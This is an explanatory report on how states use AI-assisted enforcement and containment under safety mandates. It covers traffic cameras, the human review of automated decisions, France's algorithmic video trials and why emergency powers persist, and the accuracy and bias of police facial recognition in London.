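# AI-Directed Enforcement and Containment of Populations by States under Safety Mandates

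## What are automated enforcement and containment, and what is a safety mandate?

Automated enforcement uses software for some or all of the steps in detecting a breach or risk and applying a consequence. A speed camera is a familiar example. Containment means restricting where people may go or stay, by physical barrier, checkpoint, electronic tag or digital permission. A safety mandate is a legal power or duty to act that a government justifies as protecting the public from a danger such as crime, terrorism, disease or disorder. The three combine when a state acting under a safety mandate uses software to find people who have broken a rule or seem likely to, and then fines them, stops them or keeps them out of a place.

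Automated enforcement, containment and safety mandates can each occur without the others. For example, an automated fine doesn't restrict where its recipient can go, and police can cordon off an area without computers. China's health codes combined all three during the COVID-19 pandemic, using coloured codes on people's phones to control access to transport and public places. Guided containment is containment in which software continually determines and signals where each person may go.

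A safety mandate states only a purpose. France's speed cameras, for example, go back to a law of 12 June 2003 against what the government called road violence in an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Determining whether the cameras save lives requires evidence beyond the law itself.

### What "AI-directed" adds

Much automation uses no AI. A radar camera that photographs every car above a limit applies a written rule to a measured speed, and anyone can check the result by hand.

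*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six policing, welfare, transport and military systems in six countries, and follows the OECD in defining AI systems as machines that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions which affect physical or virtual surroundings. Read literally, that definition is almost broad enough to include a radar speed camera. It is more useful to distinguish measuring from interpreting. Zwenne's (2022) teaching slides on European data protection law list speeding fines based on camera evidence as automated decision-making, alongside profiling, in which software evaluates or predicts things like a person's reliability, behaviour or movements. Enforcement is AI-directed when the output of interpreting software (a recognised face, a phone spotted in a hand, a risk score) determines whom the state acts against, or how.

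The line between AI and simpler automation is not sharp, since even reading a number plate from a photograph takes basic image recognition. A system that uses AI at one step also may not use it at the next. The police platform in Xinjiang took in data from advanced computer vision, but according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, simple rules determined whom to detain.

### The five steps, in a speeding fine

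Every system of this kind collects data, identifies a person, assesses that person, decides, and acts. Issuing a speeding fine in France involves all five steps and does little harm to anyone.

Collection happens at the roadside, where a radar measures a car's speed and photographs it. There are about 4,000 of these radars, according to the *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) of ANTAI, the state agency that runs the automated processing of offences. The radar encrypts the file and sends it to a national centre in Rennes. In the second step, software there reads the plate and, as the government told the Assemblée nationale, queries the registers of vehicles, stolen cars and rental firms. This identifies the registered holder, who may not have been driving. French law partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to name the driver within 45 days or pay a separate fine of €675.

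Assessment requires only arithmetic. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the penalty is based on the measured speed minus 5 km/h for speeds below 100 km/h, and minus 5 per cent for speeds above that. On a road with a limit of 90 km/h, a reading of 94 is reduced to 89, which is not an offence, while a reading of 97 is reduced to 92, which is.

People carry out the fourth step, deciding. Police officers and gendarmes in a dedicated unit at Rennes establish the offence, according to ANTAI's *Comprendre la chaîne de traitement automatisé des infractions routières* (2024). The government had described the system to the Assemblée nationale as entirely automated, although the same answer mentioned the officers who work there.

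The state then sends a notice to the registered holder by post or email. Paying counts as an admission and closes the matter, though the holder may lose licence points. If the recipient contests the notice, the case passes from the agency to a prosecutor, who examines it and either drops it or brings it to court. Anyone who disputes that the offence happened must first pay a deposit. In 2024 the cameras generated 20.9 million case files, or around 57,000 a day, and ANTAI sent 14.1 million first notices.

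If the recipient refuses to pay for long enough, even a very routine automated fine ends with a person who has the power to use force. Such fines look mild because most people pay them. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025) evaluates the Dutch law under which officials imposed nearly eight million traffic fines in 2024, most of them for speeding detected by automatic systems. An unpaid fine rises by 50 per cent after the first reminder and by 100 per cent after the second, so the bill can triple. The state can then take money from a bank account or send a bailiff, and in the last resort it can take the driving licence, immobilise the vehicle or detain the debtor. Detention is now rare, and the authorities reserve it for people who demonstrably will not pay, as opposed to those who cannot.

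### Where AI can take over

AI can take over three things that people used to supply along this chain, and it has taken over attention most completely. Radar can measure speed, but no simple instrument can tell whether a driver is holding a phone. Image-recognition software can make a fair attempt. In Queensland in 2024, it made 208.4 million assessments of possible phone and seatbelt offences, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). No police force could have paid people to make that many. Staff at the company that runs the cameras reviewed 2.7 million of the assessments, the state revenue office reviewed 137,000, and 114,000 fines followed.

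The next task is judgement, in which the software estimates something about a person that no photograph shows directly, such as the likelihood of fraud or of a future crime. Amsterdam built a system called SlimmeCheck to pick out welfare applications for fraud investigation. According to Sania and colleagues, its developers found in testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. Such an error is much harder to spot than a misread number plate, because nobody can check the score against a picture.

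The use of force is the least automated part of enforcement. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes Chinese police robots that patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they match until officers arrive. Other models knock suspects over or fire a net. He calls all of these robots semi-autonomous, meaning they run without human input most but not all of the time.

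### Three roles for people

People can have three different roles in relation to such a machine. In the first, a person decides each case. Two officials at the Queensland revenue office review every potential offence before a fine goes out, and in Victoria, another Australian state with a similar programme, the police make the final decision. In the second, the machine handles cases while a person supervises it and can stop it. In the third, people have written the rule and built the system, but nobody reviews the individual case before the consequence takes effect. Dutch authorities have come close to this with lapsed vehicle inspections and insurance, where software establishes the breach by comparing registers, without human involvement.

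One programme can mix these roles. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that the cameras in Victoria photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and that the police issued 188,493 infringements, or about one for every 167 vehicles. Several people check each image that the AI flags, while images that it clears are deleted automatically, usually without anyone having seen them. The software can therefore clear a driver on its own but cannot issue a fine without a person, which seems sensible. The phrase "human in the loop" is thus not very informative unless the step the human is in is also specified.

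The difference also matters in law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people only if they rest *solely* on automated processing, as Jak and Bastiaans (2018) point out in *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid*. An agency therefore has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, even if that person does no real reviewing.

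### Why a reviewer may only confirm

Human review is a person's check of a machine's output, made with the time, information and authority to reject it. If any of these is missing, the reviewer is only signing off on the output. The machine has already selected the case and supplied the evidence, so agreeing takes a second, while disagreeing takes longer and may require facts that are not on the screen. A reviewer who releases someone who later turns out to be guilty is also the obvious person to blame. Under a heavy caseload, most reviewers will agree most of the time, including when the machine is wrong.

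An extreme example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets and had a reported identification error of 10 per cent. The Israeli military has said that analysts verify each target against international law and its own directives. The investigative reports that Sania and colleagues rely on describe analysts who spent 20 seconds on a name, checking only that the target was male, to meet performance standards. If those reports are right, the analysts could have caught only a small part of the errors, because checking someone's sex does not reveal whether he is a militant.

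Traffic camera enforcement in Australia shows that human review can be a real check on automated decisions. In Victoria, staff may reject an image if they cannot tell whether an object is a phone, and police staff can take doubtful cases to a supervisor. If a driver goes to court, the police bear the cost and risk of the case, which the Victorian Auditor-General's Office regards as an incentive to get the decision right. Reviewers in Queensland also reject many cases. The company's staff passed on only about 5 per cent of what the AI had sent them, and roughly one in six of the cases that reached the revenue office ended without a fine. These rates partly reflect a deliberate choice to send people more images while the software improves.

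A low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the machine is accurate or that bored reviewers aren't checking its decisions carefully. Appeals help a little to distinguish the two. Dutch drivers filed a first-stage appeal against just over 6 per cent of traffic fines in 2023, and de Wilde and Nauta report that a third of those appeals succeeded. That is about 2 per cent of all fines, not counting those that drivers had good grounds to appeal but paid instead.

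### Algorithmic governance

Algorithmic governance is rule through software that classifies people and applies rules to them. The automated speeding fine is a small example. The software sorts vehicle holders into those over the limit and those under it, and applies a standard penalty to the first group. This way of governing is distinctive because once a system exists to enforce one rule, adding a second takes little extra work.

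In 2020, France used a ticketing system built for traffic offences to enforce new COVID-19 rules. As the government lifted its first lockdown, ANTAI added five offences to the electronic system on 18 May, including travelling on public transport without a mask. In August it added two more, which extended the mask rule to open public places, according to ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2020* (2024). Officers still had to see the violation and enter the ticket themselves, without cameras, but the notices and payment channels already existed. The agency began with road offences only, but by the end of 2024 it also processed fixed fines for 14 kinds of more serious offence, including walking onto the pitch at a stadium.

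The same technical system can enforce a mask rule that a parliament can repeal or a ban on meeting one's friends. The database query and the letter are the same in both cases, so the system can serve a lawful democracy or a repressive state. Moscow introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system in its metro, as a modern way to pay fares, and by 2022 the police had reportedly used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Sania and colleagues examined six cases and found similar enabling features, such as merged administrative records and weak checks on users, in both democracies and autocracies. Governments or vendors had explicitly justified four of the six on public safety grounds.

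The type of government may still matter. The study covers six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English. It looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so it was unlikely to find that democracies restrain these systems better. The case of SlimmeCheck suggests that they sometimes do, since it was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, and Amsterdam gave it up after audits for bias. Two countries can use much the same software but differ greatly in who writes the rule, who can successfully appeal against it, and who can switch the system off.

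No known state runs the whole chain, from the camera to the use of force, without people. Some single steps do run without people, such as the Dutch register checks and the discarding of photographs in Victoria. Officers, prosecutors, judges and bailiffs still carry out the later steps, and robots that follow a wanted person do so only until the police arrive. The extreme Tokson describes, in which one individual dominates an area through an automated force with no human allies, does not yet exist. There is already much evidence of machines that watch and sort people but little of machines that physically enforce the result, so part of this subject is still forecast.

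## How do safety mandates create such powers, and why do the powers often last?

A government can get a power of enforcement or containment by four legal routes. It can use an ordinary law, as France did to put up its speed cameras. It can also declare an emergency, rely on an exemption for security agencies, or buy a system and argue that its existing powers already cover it. The routes differ mainly in who outside the executive has to agree, and when.

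### Who has to agree

About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions contain rules for a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. The rules specify who can declare an emergency, when, and what each body may do during it. Often the executive acts first and the legislature votes later. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French cabinet declared an emergency by decree, and parliament had to pass a law to extend it beyond 12 days. Parliament passed six such laws in a row. During the emergency, the interior minister could confine people to a home address without first asking a judge.

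An ordinary statute needs a parliamentary majority before it can take effect. That takes longer, and it gives opponents a chance to attach conditions to the law or challenge it in a constitutional court.

When legislators grant an exemption, they consent once, in general terms, and the agency decides the details. The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets the heads of the CIA and of agencies that mainly enforce criminal law issue rules exempting their files from many of the act's requirements. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for national security.

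A public body may be able to buy software with only the consent of whoever controls the budget. The city of Nice ran software over footage from cameras at school entrances, on the basis that French law already allowed the cameras. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held in its *Nice* ruling that permission to film does not include permission to analyse all the footage automatically, but it could rule only after the city had installed the software.

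Nice was not unusual. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review for the French Senate, says that transport operators and local authorities were already using such software before 2023, although its legality was uncertain. The 2023 law that authorised it gave these practices a legal framework. When agencies buy the software before a statute authorises it, legislators are deciding whether to take away a power that agencies have got used to, rather than whether to create one.

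### France's Olympic experiment

The software scans live camera footage for certain events and alerts an operator. There is a sensible case for it, since SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the Comité d’évaluation, the official committee that assessed the trial.

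The French parliament authorised the experiment on 19 May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, with an end date of 31 March 2025. Its only purpose was to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, falls and dangerous crowding. The law banned facial recognition, links to other databases of personal data, and decisions about individuals based only on an alert. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use for a month at a time.

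This was a tight design by the standards of surveillance law, but the results were thin. Dumont and de La Gontrie count 47 deployments on around 800 cameras, costing about €0.9 million in total. The software was reasonably good at spotting intrusions, people moving the wrong way and overcrowding, but very bad at spotting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. *Amendement n°CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026), by two deputies opposed to the technique, adds that the software flagged street furniture and homeless people when searching for forgotten luggage.

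The senators concluded that there was too little evidence to justify either keeping or dropping the system, and recommended a longer trial. The evaluation committee said the choice was political and outside its remit. All the services that had used the software wanted to keep using it.

Pauget, in *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)*, attached an extension to the end of 2027 to a bill on transport safety. According to a submission to the Constitutional Council by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the software, the Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link to that bill. The experiment had already expired by then. It lapsed for almost a year, until a law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it to 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. One supporter told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that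 the duration seemed right, since an experiment is not meant to go on forever.

Four months later parliament moved the date again, to 2030, through a broad public-order bill known as RIPOST. The government had included the extension in the bill, K/Bidi and Faucillon persuaded a committee to delete it in June 2026, and the government restored it in July through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026). The amendment kept the purpose of preventing terrorism and serious harm, as well as the ban on facial recognition, but added political events such as summits and any site the interior minister lists. At permanently exposed sites, permission could last as long as the permission for the cameras. Parliament adopted the bill on 21 July. The Constitutional Council struck down several provisions in August, but none of those listed in La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* concerns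 algorithmic video. Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites.

The government argues that wider and more frequent use will produce a better evaluation. This has some merit, because so many officers were on the streets during the Olympics that the software had little to add, and most other deployments lasted two or three days. But the same argument could be used to extend any disappointing trial. If strong results are also a reason to make the system permanent, no result would end the experiment.

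### Why powers outlive the crisis

The best-known explanation is the ratchet argument of the economist Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the US government grew during the wars and depression of the twentieth century and shrank only partly afterwards, so each crisis began with a larger government than the last. People come to see the new arrangements as normal, and the agencies and their clients want to keep them. Americans still have income tax withheld from their wages, for example, under a system that Congress set up in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War. Bradley (2013) describes a similar concern about law, that a government may exploit a perceived emergency to gain power and leave behind precedents that distort the law in normal times.

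France's anti-terrorist powers fit Higgs's description closely, because the state gave up only some of its emergency powers. When the state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, a new law had just added softened versions of several emergency measures to the ordinary code. One lets the minister forbid a terrorism suspect to leave a given area, which must be at least the size of a municipality, whereas under the emergency the minister could keep people at home for up to 12 hours a day. The new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020 under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Parliament extended them once and then made them permanent in July 2021.

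Higgs wrote about government as a whole, but sunk costs help explain why a particular system stays. Money already spent should not affect a decision, but officials dislike scrapping equipment they fought to obtain. Keeping a system can also be rational, because running it costs much less than building it. A system that was not worth buying may therefore still be worth keeping.

Security funding for the 2026 World Cup shows how spending on an event can create capacity that outlasts it. In the tax and spending act of July 2025, the US Congress provided $625 million for the tournament's security and another $500 million for grants to help states detect and counter drones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency reserved half of the drone money for the 11 US host states and the Washington area. It planned to offer the other half to all states in the 2027 fiscal year, which began after the tournament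 ended. In 2018, Congress had given two federal departments the power to intercept threatening drones and set it to expire in 2022. Congress extended the power several times, then in December 2025 renewed it until 2031 and gave it to trained state and local police as well.

Unauthorised drones fly over American stadiums many times a year, and one carrying explosives could kill a lot of people. Congress said openly that it was funding a national programme, but the tournament made the funding urgent. Many police forces were already expanding their own drone programmes, and police can keep the detectors and trained staff without a new vote in Congress.

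Fear of blame may also help these powers last. An official may think a programme is nearly useless but see a 1 per cent chance of an attack that people would blame on its cancellation. Cancelling it would then carry a small risk of personal ruin, while keeping it would do the official no harm, because the lost liberty is spread over many people who mostly never find out. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from the French case. The services that wanted to keep the software may have found it useful, and the senators point out that an alert can help an operator even if nobody is sent to the scene.

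Safety powers can also spread through function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that French police began using automatic number-plate readers in a two-year trial in 2007 and made them permanent in 2009. According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), the RIPOST law has now extended storage of the data to a year, opened past records to searches outside judicial investigations, and allowed intelligence services to use algorithms to analyse people's movements. In China's Henan province, officials used health codes in 2022 against bank customers who wanted their savings back.

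These powers do not expand automatically, though, where each new use needs a vote. The Assemblée nationale adopted a text that would let shops use algorithmic video against theft, a very different purpose from preventing terrorism at the Olympics. A deputy tried to add the same idea to RIPOST, but the joint committee of the two chambers removed it. The Assemblée nationale's page *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) shows that a separate Senate bill to extend algorithmic video to general use had gone no further than committee at that point.

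### The case that powers recede

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule think much of this worry is misplaced. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they defend the long practice of US courts of deferring to the executive in wartime and other emergencies. They call the opposing view strict enforcement and reject the two claims it rests on, that emergency powers ratchet upwards and that frightened people support unwise policies. They question what mechanism would drive the ratchet, since a public that accepted restrictions because it felt threatened should want its liberties back once the threat has passed.

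American history gives them some support. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, ended after the Civil War, and the internment of Japanese Americans ended after the Second World War. Stronger support for security measures after an attack doesn't prove panic either. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that people may just be judging that a greater danger justifies stricter measures. Vermeule (2008) concedes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them, which is much harder to show.

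Their case for deference also depends on how courts compare with the government. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule argue that democracies are no more likely to fail in emergencies than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct failures during emergencies. Judges know less than the government about the threat, and a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths.

Those who favour judicial deference to governments on security are right that a power's survival does not prove it excessive. French legislators may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that the terrorist threat persists. But the wartime internment of Japanese Americans is an awkward example for the case for deference. Roughly 120,000 people lost their homes and freedom, and the Supreme Court deferred to the government in 1944. The power eventually receded, but that did little for those people. The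 government apologised and paid compensation in 1988.

Software also weakens the pressure that used to make governments give up such powers. Armies and internment camps are expensive, so taxpayers have a reason to want them gone. Analysing the footage of 800 cameras cost France under a million euros, and few people will campaign to save that amount. The risk of terrorism or crime also has no clear end date, unlike a war.

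A middle position leaves the government free to act at first and lets courts decide later whether the emergency is over. *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this "ex post sunsetting" and finds it in the opinions of Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who treated the existence and duration of an emergency as questions of fact. In 1924 he applied this approach to emergency rent controls in Washington, D.C.

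In 2025, a fixed deadline ended a president's emergency control of the police in Washington, D.C. On 11 August, President Trump declared a "crime emergency" there and took control of the city's police under section 740 of the Home Rule Act of 1973. That section lets a president do this without anyone else's agreement if he finds that special conditions of an emergency nature exist. The city's police figures showed violent crime in 2024 at its lowest level in about 30 years, although the administration disputed them. Under the act, control lapses after 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress did not, and it lapsed on 10 September.

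So far, this supports Posner and Vermeule. But much of the federal presence in the streets continued under legal powers that the deadline did not end. The National Guard troops Trump had deployed alongside the police takeover stayed because his command of them rests on other laws, which have no 30-day limit. The mayor had also ordered the city to keep coordinating with federal agencies. A federal judge ruled in November that the Guard deployment was probably unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue while the case went on.

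### Do emergencies damage democracies?

In the V-Dem Institute paper *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether democratic decline was more likely under a state of emergency. They say nobody had tested this statistically before. They found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, and raised the estimate to 75 per cent in the revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020). There they argue that emergencies are ideal tools for eroding democracy because they let leaders bypass constraints while appearing to respect the constitution.

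These are relative figures. If five in a hundred democracies would otherwise have declined, a 59 per cent increase would raise that to about eight, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

The bigger problem is that a war or an attempted coup can both push a government into declaring an emergency and weaken democracy directly. A leader who already intends to dismantle the courts may also declare an emergency as one step among several, in which case the emergency is part of the decline rather than its origin. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this when they compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed up its decay. Separating the two explanations would require comparing countries that suffered similar crises where only some declared an emergency, and there are not many such pairs. The finding is a good reason to watch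 a government that declares an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the declaration itself harms democracy.

The study also covers only declared emergencies, so its number, whatever the right one is, does not measure the effect of powers introduced without one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. France's video software has never depended on a state of emergency, and neither do systems that an agency buys under its existing powers.

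### Powers that did end

Some governments have switched such systems off and deleted the data. These examples were chosen because the systems ended, so they cannot show how common that is, but they suggest what makes shutting a system down easier.

Norway's public health institute launched a contact-tracing app in April 2020 that sent users' locations to a central database. In June the data protection authority objected that the app was no longer proportionate because few people were infected or using it. The institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. In Australia, parliament made it a crime to use data from the COVIDSafe app for anything except contact tracing, and required the central data to be deleted when the app closed. Phones deleted their records of contacts after 21 days. The government closed the app in August 2022. It had found 17 close contacts that human tracers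 had missed.

Singapore is a more mixed case. Ministers had promised to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 the government admitted that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. The government deleted the data in early 2023, except for the records in the murder case.

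France itself let a much more intrusive power expire. From the summer of 2021, people needed a health pass to enter cafés or board long-distance trains. Parliament postponed the legislation's end date more than once, but chose not to renew the powers when they expired at the end of July 2022. Britain abolished an older system, its identity cards, in 2010 after a change of government, and officials destroyed the register behind them the following February.

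Sunset clauses helped in France because they made powers expire unless a majority voted to keep them. Otherwise, opponents would have needed a majority to repeal a power. This is why the video experiment lapsed for most of a year, but a sunset clause does not end a power when its supporters have the votes to renew it.

Collecting only narrow data also helped, because few other agencies will ask to keep it. A tax inspector or a detective has little use for a three-week-old list of nearby phones. It also matters who holds the data and who can obtain it. In Australia, a digital agency ran the store, health officials used the data, and the police had no right to it. In Singapore, a general criminal procedure law let the police obtain data that a health programme had collected, and a promise about how the data would be used did not protect it until parliament put that promise into law.

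The pandemic tools also had few supporters left by the end. Health officials had stopped tracing contacts, and millions of people were tired of showing their phones. By contrast, the services that operate algorithmic video want to keep it, and hardly any members of the public contacted the authorities about the French trial, which the evaluation committee found puzzling. People turned away from a café knew they were being checked, but a passenger crossing the Gare du Nord may not know that software is analysing the crowd.

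## How does software pick out a person, and how often is it wrong?

The French law on algorithmic video bans facial recognition, but police in London use it to search crowds for particular faces. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) aims cameras at a small area of pavement, and software compares everyone who walks through it with a watchlist, a list of people or vehicles that a system searches for. This is called live facial recognition. We start with the Met because it publishes the results of every deployment, which few users of such software do.

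### From a face to an alert

The software finds a face in the picture and passes it through a program called a neural network, which turns the face into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. Engineers tune the network on a very large number of photographs until two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose.

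The police put the watchlist photographs through the same network in advance, and the software then compares each passer-by's list of numbers with the lists from those photographs. One common method scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, multiplies two lists number by number, and adds the products. In an invented example with three numbers instead of hundreds, if a watchlist photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a passer-by gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A second passer-by, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0.36. NEC, the Japanese company that supplies the Met, has its own scoring method, but its scale also runs from 0 to 1, according to Computer Weekly.

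The threshold is the score at which the software raises an alert. The Met sets it at 0.64, so on that scale the first passer-by would trigger an alert and the second would not. After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Met says the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match.

### What moving the threshold does

The software can miss a wanted person, or it can produce a false match, an alert that wrongly identifies someone as a person on the watchlist. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines the true positive identification rate as the chance that the software correctly identifies someone on the watchlist, and the false positive identification rate as the chance that it wrongly identifies someone who isn't.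 Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the software produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better algorithm or better photographs.

British police can use retrospective facial recognition, which works on stored images after the event, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match because the software was biased, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects and won a return to the biased version. The complaint had some substance, since some of the lost matches would presumably have been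 correct, but the lower threshold harmed people other than those who lobbied for it.

### Laboratory accuracy

The best-known tests of face recognition software come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its one-to-one test measures how accurately an algorithm can tell whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers results from March 2026, when NIST had tested more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08 per cent of true matches at a setting that allowed one false match per million comparisons.

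Live facial recognition compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist. If the software is set to allow one false match per million comparisons and the list has 18,000 people on it, it would wrongly match about 1.8 per cent of passers-by, or one in 56, so police searching crowds need a far stricter setting.

NIST's one-to-many test, which searches a large collection for one face, is closer to police work. NIST (2021) calls the share of people the software fails to find the false negative identification rate. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15 per cent at a fixed rate of false matches, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). A year later, the American company ROC's algorithm missed "just below 0.001 percent" in a search of 1.6 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST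 tests*. That figure is probably a mistake for a proportion of 0.001, which is 0.1 per cent. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, claims top results in the August 2026 edition of the test.

These tests mostly use photographs of people standing still and facing a camera. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the Met's NEC software on people walking past cameras, for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software identified 89 per cent of those on the list and wrongly matched about one in 6,000 of those who weren't. Its miss rate of 11 per cent is much worse than the earlier figure of 0.15 per cent, but the software is still useful to the police.

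### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. At one setting, the false positive identification rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent, so about one search in ten for a Black woman who wasn't in the database would have returned somebody else.

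The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says police are confident that training and established procedures protect the public from this bias. But the inspection the Home Office ordered found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). In an accompanying survey of 779 database users, about a third either wrongly thought that a match legally counts as evidence of identification or were unsure.

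NEC's live software did better. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6, but told MPs that the system starts to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds. A high threshold reduces the disparity mainly because it produces few false matches in any group.

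The rate of correct matches can also differ between groups. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) reports that two studies of the force's software found no excess of false identifications but did find disparities in correct identifications. Such disparities don't wrong innocent passers-by, but they make wanted people from one group more likely to be caught than equally wanted people from another.

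### Why most alerts can be wrong

The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The software detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches about one in 10,000 of the others. It raises about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so more than half are wrong, even though the software correctly ignores 99.99 per cent of the people who aren't wanted.

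If the same software scans 10 million passers-by, 100 of whom are wanted, about 90 alerts will be right and 1,000 will be wrong. The share of alerts that are right is lower than before because wanted people now make up one in 100,000 of the crowd instead of one in 10,000. If *w* is the share of passers-by who are wanted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-match rate for everyone else, the share of alerts that are right is *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*). When *w* is much smaller than *f*, most alerts are wrong.

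British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations in 18 deployments between February and July 2026. The system raised one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. One false match in half a million faces is a very low error rate, but the trial found nobody and cost more than £320,000.

### The London figures

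The Metropolitan Police's results are very different. The rows of its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which run from 6 January to 16 October, add up to roughly 295 deployments, 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Most watchlists had between 17,000 and 18,700 people on them. Officers confirmed 17 false alerts, or about one for every 270,000 faces, and recorded about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, about 98 per cent of alerts would have been right.

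Live facial recognition works this well partly because the false-match rate is low and partly because the Met sends its vans mostly to places it classes as crime hotspots, where about one face in 1,600 triggers an alert. The software has also improved, or at least the police have learned to use it better. False matches made up 87.5 per cent of alerts in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

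A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest, and about a third of the alerts in 2026 led to no action. One likely reason is that the watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions. An alert lets the police check whether these people are obeying their conditions, and they may be. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

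The log also cannot show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The Met's threshold is stricter than the 0.6 at which Mansfield measured 89 per cent detection, so the Met may well be missing more than 11 per cent of them.

The Met's annual review counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of those people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. But officers held Shaun Thompson, a Londoner whom the system wrongly matched in 2024, for 30 minutes, according to the South East Londoner article.

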